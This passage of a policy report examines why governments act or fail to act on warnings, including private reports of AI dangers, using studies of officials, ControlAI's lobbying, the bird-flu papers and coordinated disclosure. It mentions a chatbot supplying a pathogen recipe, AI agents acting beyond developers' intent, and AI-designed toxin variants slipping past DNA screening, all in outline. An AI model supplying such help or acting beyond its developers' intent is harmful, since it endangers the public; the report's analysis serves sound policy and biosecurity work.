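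The study also examined why voters didn't care about preparedness projects. They were just as indifferent to projects that began and ended within one president's term, so the reason doesn't seem to be that the benefits often arrive under a later president. Larger projects, which should have been easier to notice, won no more support. The best-supported explanation is that voters like to receive money. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would reward it if it did. It also can't rule out the simplest explanation, which is that people don't notice when a flood has been prevented.

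Voters don't always ignore prevention. Healy and Malhotra mention the large sums the government spent on airport security after September 11, when the danger was fresh and every passenger could see the precautions. They also describe Project Impact, a programme in the late 1990s that gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' share of the presidential vote was 1.9 points more favourable to them in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the communities could explain this. If the effect was real, voters may reward preparation they can see and take part in, which a secret programme can't offer them.

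### Threats that belong to nobody

In the same foreword, Schelling lists dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the causes of surprise. Officials can easily make this assumption about a threat that crosses departments. The AI tutor would concern those responsible for science, health, trade, policing and defence, and each could reasonably think the problem belonged more to another. An agency that volunteers must fund the work from its own budget and take the blame for any failure, while sharing the credit for success.

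A government may also fail to act because different departments hold different parts of a warning. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 recalls that in the summer before September 11, one memo noted a suspicious number of people at flight schools in Arizona, and separate intelligence showed that two known Al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Nobody put these together in a way that made officials act.

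The article proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials, whose assessments would go to one senior person in the White House who would decide what to do next. Davis, who had worked with the CIA since 1956, thought the whole government, and not only its intelligence agencies, should be responsible for strategic warning, which concerns dangers that are not yet imminent. But a duty shared by the whole government can easily become one that everyone leaves to somebody else. Naming one person deals with that risk better, though that person would still have limited time and could leave a threat unaddressed.

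### A crisis every month

Suppose a threat has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 units of harm, and a small team could remove it with one month's work. The same team handles crises, and neglecting this month's crisis would cause 10 units of harm. These numbers are illustrative.

Putting off the work for a month means a loss of about 0.8 units, a twelfth of 1% of 1,000. Since 10 is far more than 0.8, the team deals with the crisis. When a new crisis comes the next month, the team makes the same calculation and puts the work off again.

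| How long the team puts off the work | Expected harm | Chance that nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 10 | 99% |
| 2 years | 20 | 98% |
| 5 years | 49 | 95% |
| 10 years | 96 | 90% |

After ten years, the team has accepted about 96 units of expected harm to avoid losing 10 units once. Its arithmetic was correct every month, but it was making the wrong comparison. Delay adds only 0.8 units of expected harm if the team does the work next month. If every month will be like this one, the choice is between losing 10 units now and losing 96 over the decade. The two options are equal when the delay lasts about a year, so the team should wait if it can count on a quiet month before then, and otherwise leave one crisis unattended. Officials may still keep waiting for the full ten years, because it is tempting to believe each month that the next will be quieter.

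The last column shows why experience may not correct the mistake. Nine out of ten governments that ignored this threat for a decade would see no harm from it and could conclude that they had been right. An official who holds the job for two years has a 98% chance of leaving before the threat causes any harm. An official who neglects a crisis, however, may have to explain that to the minister within a week.

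The example favors early action, because a month's work removes the threat completely and everyone knows the odds. If neglecting the crisis would do 100 units of harm instead of 10, the team would be right to put the work off for all ten years. Real officials don't know either number, so they can't tell from the calculation alone whether they are being prudent or repeating the same mistake.

### A private report on AI

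A finder who reports an AI danger privately meets all these obstacles, and secrecy makes some of them worse. The public can't demand action on a danger it hasn't heard about, or thank anyone for taking it. The finder is deliberately keeping the problem in Downs's first stage. If officials do nothing, nobody outside the conversation will ask why. Secrecy has one political advantage, because companies and campaigners can't lobby against a measure they don't know about, but this helps only if an official already wants to act.

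Few officials can judge such a report. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that governments don't fully understand what AI models can do and lack companies' data on suspicious users. The companies lack the secret intelligence about who might want to misuse a model and how. So the official who receives the researchers' trial may need help from a biologist, an AI specialist and an intelligence analyst, who probably work in different places. An official who doesn't understand the report can leave it for later without making the argument that rejecting it would require.

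A vivid demonstration can make a non-urgent threat harder to ignore. Hersman and Nelson describe how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed officials next door to the White House in 2023. He brought a sealed container of test tubes holding the ingredients for something that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled. He said that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe, along with ideas about targets and the best weather for an attack.

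But demonstrations favour the dangers that are easiest to dramatise, and an official who receives ten private reports will probably remember the one that came with test tubes. Hersman and Nelson think AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, and too little on states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. They don't blame Casagrande's briefing for this. Some focus on pandemics is sensible, because pandemics could kill so many people.

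The timing of AI threats is also uncertain. The researchers can tell officials what the model does now, but not whether anyone will misuse it next month or in five years. Without a date, failing to act never becomes obviously wrong. In summer 2026, AI agents did things their developers never intended, but the incidents caused no serious harm, and the former cybersecurity chief thinks this makes them easy to dismiss.

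Officials may also distrust the finder. A company that reports that its model is dangerous is also advertising how powerful the model is, and may be hoping for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. An outside evaluator may sell the kind of test it recommends, and an academic may want a grant. Officials can reasonably allow for these motives, but nearly all the people who know most about advanced AI models have some stake in them, so an official who listens only to disinterested finders will hear very little. It would be more useful to ask for evidence the finder's motives can't affect, such as a repeat of the trial by government testers.

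### When it is right to wait

Officials who leave a warning alone are often right. The cases that writers cite against them, such as Pearl Harbor, September 11 and the Fukushima nuclear accident, are all disasters, and investigators looked for the warnings afterwards. People rarely compile warnings that no disaster followed. Thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but are also less well known, according to the US Army War College's War Room in its introduction to a podcast with Betts. The famous failures show that ignoring a warning can be terrible, but not how often it is a mistake.

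Screening reports would help less than one might hope, because false warnings will outnumber true ones whenever real threats are rare enough. A hypothetical clearinghouse might receive 1,000 reports in a year, of which 20 concern threats that would eventually cause serious harm. Even if its staff correctly flagged 90% of those 20 and wrongly flagged only 10% of the others, they would send on 18 true warnings and 98 false ones, so only about one flagged report in six would be right. A government that launched a major programme in response to each of the 116 would waste most of its effort and have little attention left for anything else.

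A one-in-six chance of catastrophe can still justify a lot of work. A warning can be reasonable even if the catastrophe never happens, just as buying home insurance is reasonable even if the house never burns down. The difficulty is choosing a response that is worthwhile even though the warning is probably wrong.

Governments that act early can also target the wrong danger. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings*, note that in 1977 Congress required warnings on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, though saccharin posed minimal danger compared with products that already carried warnings, such as cigarettes and insecticides. A mistaken label does limited damage, but overreacting to ambiguous evidence can do much more. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of the invasion of Iraq over its supposed weapons of mass destruction.

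And waiting can bring better information. In 2013 a government could have rushed to develop a new antitoxin for the supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin, and would then have discovered that an existing one worked. The value of waiting can be put into the earlier example by supposing that there is only one chance in five that the threat is real:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the threat for ten years | 19 |
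| Do the work now and neglect one crisis | 10 |
| Run a six-month test, then do the work only if the threat is real | 3, plus the cost of the test |

In the last row, six months of delay adds 1 unit of expected harm, and a one-in-five chance of spending 10 units afterwards adds 2. Testing first is the best choice if the test costs less than 7 units, but only if somebody runs the test and the official returns to the question when the result arrives. Otherwise, the delay continues for the full ten years.

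This seems to me to be the real disagreement between those who want early action and those who prefer to wait.

### Which threats deserve early action

Officials can't know which warnings will come true, but they can compare how long a remedy would take with how much notice they are likely to get. If they waited for proof of an attack before replacing vulnerable cryptography, they would start too late. A company may be able to block a newly discovered jailbreak within days, so its managers can more safely wait for good evidence before making a model less useful to everyone.

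Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. A government that wrongly discouraged research on mirror bacteria could change its mind, but nobody could remove the bacteria once they had spread through the soil. This favours early action on mirror life even if the danger is quite unlikely. But almost any threat sounds irreversible when people who want action describe the worst case, and restrictions can be hard to remove once an agency exists to enforce them. The official should ask for the steps between the finding and the catastrophe, and for evidence about the hardest step, such as making the molecules in the VX case.

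Some measures are worthwhile even if the warning is wrong. Closer screening of DNA orders would protect people against many would-be attackers, whether or not those attackers could learn anything from a particular AI model. An official may support such a measure without being convinced by the finding or predicting when the threat will arrive.

Finally, an official who decides to wait can write down what would change that decision, who will look for it and when they will report back. A trial with a dozen beginners in each group is too small to justify withdrawing the AI tutor from everyone who uses it, but it does justify paying for a trial with a hundred in each group, run by people with no connection to the company or the two researchers. The official could decide in advance how large a difference between the groups would prompt a call to the developer, and give one named person three months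 to report the result.

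## What moves officials from knowing to acting?

An official can read a warning, believe it and still do nothing. Economists have studied this gap experimentally by giving evidence about ordinary policies to some officials and not to others, but those policies are cheap and few people oppose them. The political reaction to AI in 2026 involved the kind of danger this report covers, but so much happened at once that it is hard to tell which event led anyone to act.

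### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether mayors would adopt a policy after hearing the research on it. The policy was a letter reminding people to pay their taxes, which trials in several countries had found to work. At a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors about to begin a term, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session, where a presenter explained the trials and handed out a printed summary.

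Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent reminders. Where the mayor had not been invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by about 10 percentage points, a large effect for 45 minutes. But only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so inviting a hundred mayors changed the policy of about four municipalities.

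Mayors who couldn't run again seemed as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so the hope of winning votes probably doesn't explain the result. Hjort and colleagues think the research itself changed minds, but they can't rule out that a plain recommendation from the same organisers would have worked as well.

In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then give up some of their prize-draw tickets to see the result of a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36 and moved their guesses towards the result after seeing it. About a quarter didn't change their guesses.

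Some officials fail to act only because nobody has told them what the research found, and they are willing to listen when somebody does. This is encouraging for anyone considering a private report.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied officials who already had the evidence. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler demand for an unpaid fine. The city had helped design the change and approved it. Starting in 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department involved whether it was using the new version. Only 27% of the trials had led to adoption.

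| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Clearly positive result | 30% |
| Positive but possibly due to chance | 25% |
| Negative result | 25% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% |
| Contact had left | 19% |
| City already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City created the message for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to which changes cities adopted. They adopted changes that had clearly worked only slightly more often than changes that had failed. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, but that could be chance.

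Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent a similar message. If it did, someone's job included sending it, and adopting the result meant changing a few words. If the message was new, somebody had to find the staff and set up a routine, and usually nobody did. Academics and behavioural scientists had predicted an 11-percentage-point gap in adoption between the two groups, but the actual gap was 55 points.

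Whether a city already had a letter wasn't random, so another difference between the trials could explain part of the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues checked several other explanations. The gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and also appeared between trials within the same city. They conclude that the main cause is organisational inertia.

They also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. The employees said leaders needed to make adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders among the least helpful options. People don't always know what would change their own behaviour, but these answers fit what the cities did.

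### How officials read a result

Officials who do read the evidence can misjudge it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff at aid agencies. In the main experiment, participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented results and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant expected.

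Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was. Together, these biases could lead them to expect a programme to work almost 10% better than the evidence justified. The policymakers also started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But all three groups, including the researchers, had similar biases.

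Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news among the Brazilian officials and didn't find it, though some of their estimates were imprecise. Both teams found that officials give too little weight to a study's precision. One study that the Brazilians saw was about eleven times as large as another. Under a standard statistical rule, they should have given it about eleven times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it less than twice as much.

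Neither experiment involved a warning. If the preference for good news is real and applies to dangers, officials may respond less to evidence that an AI model is riskier than expected than to evidence that it is safer. If they neglect precision, they could also overreact to weak evidence, because a frightening result from a dozen beginners might sway them almost as much as the same result from a thousand.

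Vivalt and Coville found a partial remedy, which was to show people the number of participants instead of a confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data). People then took better account of precision. The two researchers with the AI tutor should therefore write "twelve people in each group" near the top of their report.

### Emails to legislators about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment on how politicians respond to information about AI. They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received expert information, others received a story, and the control group received only a description of the think tank. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give the example of Robert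 Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Legislators were equally interested in ethical and economic accounts of AI. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, and so did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

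"Engagement" here means clicking a link, or registering for or attending an online seminar. An email that attracts a third more clicks may not change any votes. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI was much more novel. It is reasonable evidence that a true story can get a busy legislator to open a report, but it doesn't show what the legislator does afterward.

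Congressional staff often use research to defend a position the member already holds. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, found that this is more common than using it to form new policies. Someone with an AI-risk finding may therefore get further with a legislator who is already working on biosecurity or online safety than with a more powerful one who isn't.

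### How far these results apply to rare dangers

A briefing about an AI danger would probably change policy less often than the 10-point increase among the mayors suggests. Tax reminders are cheap and bring in money, no industry lobbies against them, and a mayor can soon see whether they worked. Restricting an AI model costs its developer money and annoys its users, and if the restriction prevents a disaster, nobody sees that it did.

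Higher stakes could have the opposite effect and make officials more likely to act. An official who ignores a warning about a weapon might be responsible for many deaths, while a mayor who ignores a tax letter loses some revenue. American officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours of a private warning, far faster than any city adopted a letter. We can't tell from any of the experiments which of the two effects is stronger.

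The finding about inertia is more likely to apply, because it depends more on how organisations work than on what they work on. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in municipalities that already sent some reminder, though they note another possible explanation. A national clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities would be like a new letter, because it would need new staff and a new routine. Asking a government testing body to add to its existing tests one question about coaching beginners would be like rewording an existing letter.

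The bigger the danger, the less likely an existing routine is to cover it. Someone who finds a serious threat may therefore have to ask for a small change that officials will probably make, while knowing that only a large one would be enough.

### Does one risk crowd out another?

Some critics worry that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. If these critics are right, a finder who gets officials to take up a distant threat may draw their attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

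Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online experiments in 2024. They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI destroying humanity, headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, headlines about AI's benefits, or no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

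The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

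This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about two things at once. But officials have to divide budgets and choose which bills to prioritize, which the participants didn't, so a warning about one risk could still draw officials' attention away from others. A fairer test would show only some officials a warning about catastrophe, then ask all of them to divide a fixed amount of money or staff time among AI risks.

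### Hacking and biology in 2026

Hacking and biology have been among experts' main worries about AI for years, but in 2026 hacking got much more attention from the US government. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models can do in biology, attributes this to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos in April and says that biology has not yet had a comparable moment.

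It offers a good explanation for the difference. An AI model can find a flaw in a computer system, write the code to exploit it and run that code, all on a computer. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials and work in a laboratory. AI is therefore more likely to become dangerous gradually in biology, as each new model helps a bit more with designing a protein or fixing a failed experiment, and there may be no single day when it obviously becomes a threat. Officials could also run Mythos on their own networks and see its findings within hours, whereas nobody can safely run an equivalent test with a germ.

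SecureBio has combined several tests into an index that shows models improving steadily at tasks relevant to biological weapons. A reader of the article asked whether a higher score means that a model makes a beginner more dangerous in a real laboratory or only that it is better at tests. The index alone isn't enough to tell. A larger version of the two researchers' trial would come closer to an answer, because that trial measured whether people actually did better.

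SecureBio makes three requests of the US government:

- Require independent tests of biological capabilities for any model the government buys or uses, and offer some legal protection to developers that submit their models and fix the problems.
- Standardise the tests so that scores for different models are comparable.
- Set national rules to keep advanced biological capabilities from users whose identity nobody has checked.

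The first two would create more work for organisations like SecureBio, so officials should also seek advice elsewhere. But the requests are specific, and the first works through software purchasing, which the government already does. In July 2025, almost a year before the dispute over Fable, the US government's AI Action Plan called for better testing of AI. So officials can take some interest in a danger without a crisis, though they seem to move more slowly.

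A crisis doesn't guarantee a good response either. SecureBio points out that defenders got Mythos first only because one company chose to act responsibly. With Fable, officials improvised and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users.

### Attention and law after the Hugging Face breach

Six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter about cyberattacks, saying there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Huo (2026) names both the breach and the resignation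 as events that caught the public's attention, in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*.

New federal law took longer and was still only a prospect in November, four months after the breach and two months after the resignation. After Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The Democrats take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas.

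Candidates in November talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A Congress elected on those issues could pass several AI laws without addressing models that teach dangerous laboratory work. Transformer also judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and industry-funded groups did poorly.

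State legislatures have been busier. In 2025 they considered more than 1,000 AI bills, and 38 states passed roughly 100 laws (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*). Most of the effort went into familiar concerns, such as protecting consumers and children or deciding how state agencies should use AI.

Publicity can also draw public comment without changing what officials do. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited the public to comment on AI risks. Few people took part, and policymakers did not appear to respond to those who did.

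### Why 2026 can't show what publicity does

Officials learned about Mythos from private briefings and their own tests as well as from public information, and the June restrictions followed Amazon's private warning about Fable. Mythos therefore doesn't show that a finding has to become public before a government will act. Someone could use the same events to argue that private reports work best.

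The comparison with biology doesn't settle the matter, because hacking and biology differ in more than publicity. Software flaws are easier to demonstrate and usually have an obvious fix. Officials might have acted on hacking first even if both dangers had received the same coverage.

The events of the autumn are even harder to separate. The resignation came less than two months after the breach, and the election campaign was already under way. News coverage can follow politics as well as lead it, since reporters write more about a subject once politicians argue over it. If a private report led an agency to fix something quietly in 2026, the fix won't appear in any account of the year.

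### A campaign of private briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has privately briefed hundreds of politicians. Most information about the results comes from the group or its allies. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first meetings with British politicians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. ControlAI asked the politicians to support a public statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and mentions the risk of extinction. Staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but more than 100 politicians signed the statement.

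García Martínez, who leads this work, says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After about 40 or 50, politicians began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

By May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by members of an allied group who declare a conflict of interest. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting the cause later signed. This figure may overstate the effect of the meetings, because politicians who agree to meet are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, and nobody compared them with similar politicians who had no meeting. García Martínez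 also acknowledges other influences, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited politicians unusually quickly for its size, but still has a long way to go. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during that campaign, so it relied much more on public pressure than ControlAI does.

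ControlAI's supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Attaching the power to a bill already before Parliament was sensible, for the same reason that cities found it easier to reword an existing letter. When lgonza wrote, the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment. After the statement passed 100 supporters, the department responsible for AI said that its position "has not changed", according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

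The supporters are mostly backbenchers and peers, who can ask questions but can't direct a department. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and others favourable to the industry had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, and ControlAI had about one. ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the difference may help explain why the government's position stayed the same.

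The campaign has spread to other countries. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The group says its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff testified. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, written in July, the journalist Ahmed (2026) thought that politicians in London increasingly believed it should be. This is some outside evidence that views are changing, but not that briefings changed them.

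ControlAI's experience is also only partly relevant to a secret finding, because its meetings were private but the information was already public, and the aim was to get politicians to speak out. García Martínez thinks politicians recruiting their colleagues worked best, and a politician who receives a confidential report can't do that in the same way.

A group that briefs this many politicians could test whether its briefings change what they do. It could list offices, contact a random half this year, and compare what the two halves do before contacting the rest. Politicians talk to each other, which would make the comparison less reliable, so it might work better to randomly choose whole legislatures, such as those of the American states.

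### What seems to help

People who brief governments tend to recommend the same few things. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| What helps | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A ready remedy that fits an existing routine | Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing messages and 12% of new messages | Fairly strong, but only for letters, emails and the like |
| A named owner | Cities adopted more changes if their contact for the trial still worked there, and employees wanted leaders to make adoption a priority | Suggestive, and the first difference could be chance |
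| A specific request | The mayors heard about one cheap policy they could adopt at once | Weak, because nobody compared it with a vague request |
| A trusted messenger | The mayors' own association hosted the session, and ControlAI says that introductions from colleagues helped | Weak, because nobody varied the messenger |
| A deadline | No experiment tested one, and city employees thought reminders would help little | None |

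A weak rating means only that nobody has tested the idea properly. A specific request probably helps at least a little, since an official who doesn't know what a finder wants can hardly do it. Making one takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even on weak evidence.

Trusted messengers are harder to find. Rutgers (2024) describes a project to explore whether state legislators with scientific training could pass research on to their colleagues, who often already rely on them for scientific information. The idea is promising for AI, particularly if both parties have such legislators. García Martínez noticed little difference between parties in Britain. In the United States, AI policy seemed bipartisan at first but may not stay that way, a concern behind the survey of 129 state legislators that Schiff helped conduct for *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

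Deadlines have the least evidence that they work, though they are the obvious answer to a threat that officials can always put off dealing with. A date the finder makes up has no force if nothing happens when it passes. A date already on the official's calendar, such as the next round of model tests or the day a bill goes to committee, might work better.

For the two researchers, all this suggests a short message with a modest request. They could ask the government's AI testers to include a trial with beginners in their next evaluation of the model, and attach instructions for running one. They could send the message through a biologist who already advises the testers, and ask for the name of the person who will decide. The testers might say no, but the researchers would know whom to ask again when they have results from more than two dozen people.

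## Can a finding be shared in stages, or with only some people?

The two researchers could send the company their jailbreak now, describe it to the public in three months, and show the full materials from their trial only to vetted scientists. Somebody would have to vet those scientists. American officials tried to arrange this for two papers on bird flu in 2011, but failed.

### The bird-flu papers

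Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. In autumn 2011, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers before publication. Before these experiments, nobody had been sure that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. The board wanted health officials to know that it could, so it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes this step as unprecedented.

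The journals, *Science* and *Nature*, didn't have to obey. They agreed to consider leaving out the details, but only if flu researchers and the people who monitor the virus could still get them. The plan therefore needed a list of approved readers and somebody to run it. Officials began working on this, but told the board when it met again in March 2012 that they had not yet found a way to do it. The health department, which had funded the research, eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

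Somebody would have had to store the details, decide who qualified (including scientists who entered the field later) and penalise anyone who passed them on. Foreign readers made this harder. Countries where bird flu is common supply virus samples under an international agreement that links the samples to a share in the benefits of the research, and the World Health Organization feared that they would send fewer if the results were restricted. American export rules exempt ordinary academic research, but not research that the government insists on reviewing for security before publication. Without the exemption, a laboratory might need a licence to share its methods with a foreign colleague in the same building.

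The reasons the board gave for giving up, in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), were mostly about the science rather than the failure to build the list. The authors had revised their papers and presented new data. One explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. Most members concluded that nobody could misuse the papers soon, that knowing the mutations might help people monitor the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The board voted unanimously to back full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to back full publication of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The six who voted against it thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to someone planning harm, and that existing monitoring was too slow to gain much from it. Both journals then published the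 revised papers, including the methods.

The missing list probably still mattered, because without it the board couldn't have the compromise it had first recommended. Members never said how much weight they gave each reason, and part of their evidence came from a classified briefing, so outsiders can't tell how many would have chosen restricted access if it had existed. The board did say that the need for such a system "has never been more apparent". CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

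Later that year the board listed four signs that a bird-flu result might need special handling: the virus could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, vaccines and drugs were inadequate, and misusing the result would require little further information or rare skill. The board suggested that if inadequate vaccines and drugs were the problem, scientists might delay publication until better countermeasures were widely available. People who find flaws in software had been doing something similar for decades.

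### Why an embargo needs a deadline

Coordinated disclosure in software security usually goes like this:

1. The finder privately tells the software's maker, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has handled these reports since 1988.
2. The coordinator warns any other makers whose products have the same flaw, and everyone agrees to an embargo, often of a few months.
3. The makers write a fix and send it to users.
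4. The finder publishes when the fix is out or the embargo ends.

The deadline gives the company a reason to act. Fixing a flaw costs it money immediately, while most of the danger falls on customers who don't know about the flaw. If the finder promises to keep quiet until the flaw is fixed, the company can keep postponing the work, as the overworked officials did with their non-urgent threat. With a deadline, the company knows when its customers will find out about the flaw and whether the company did anything about it.

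Organisations that receive reports of AI flaws told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they need to know whether the finder has published the finding or is about to, because this affects which reports they deal with first. Only two of the 12 reporting systems that *FLARE-AI* surveyed included this question.

Waiting is also risky, since someone hostile may find the flaw independently. If the chance of this is 5% a month, the chance that it happens during a three-month embargo is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

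| Length of embargo | Chance that someone hostile finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% |
| 3 months | 14% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 46% |
| 24 months | 71% |

A deadline can also backfire if it arrives before the fix. Suppose a company would take a year to fix a flaw without a deadline, with a 46% risk that somebody hostile learns of the flaw first. With a three-month deadline, the company has an 80% chance of finishing in time. If it doesn't, the finder publishes anyway and somebody hostile is sure to read it. The total risk is then 31%, of which 14% comes from the three-month embargo and 17% from the chance of a missed deadline. With these numbers, the deadline lowers the risk unless the company would miss it more than 37% of the time.

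But if the company would have finished in six months without any pressure, a one-in-five chance of missing the deadline makes setting one a mistake, because 31% is worse than 26%. A finder can reduce this danger by granting a short extension to a company that is visibly close to a fix. But if finders always grant one, companies will stop taking the deadline seriously.

### The Paraphrase Project

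In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, used this approach for a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order check each request for sequences that could produce something dangerous, mostly by looking for similarity to known threats. Horvitz asked Wittmann whether free AI tools for designing proteins could change a toxin's sequence enough that screening software would not match it to a known threat, while keeping the toxin's shape and perhaps its effect. They wanted an example for an October workshop on AI and biosecurity.

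Researchers generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin and asked DNA companies to run them through their screening software. The software caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. Jake Beal, whose team made one of the screening programs, said the versions went through "like a hot knife through butter". At a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council held up the paper describing the test and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it.

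They shared the finding with only a few trusted contacts, including some in government, and worked with the screening companies on a fix. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. The group then spent months checking that the patch worked for proteins other than ricin. They generated roughly 70,000 disguised versions of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses.

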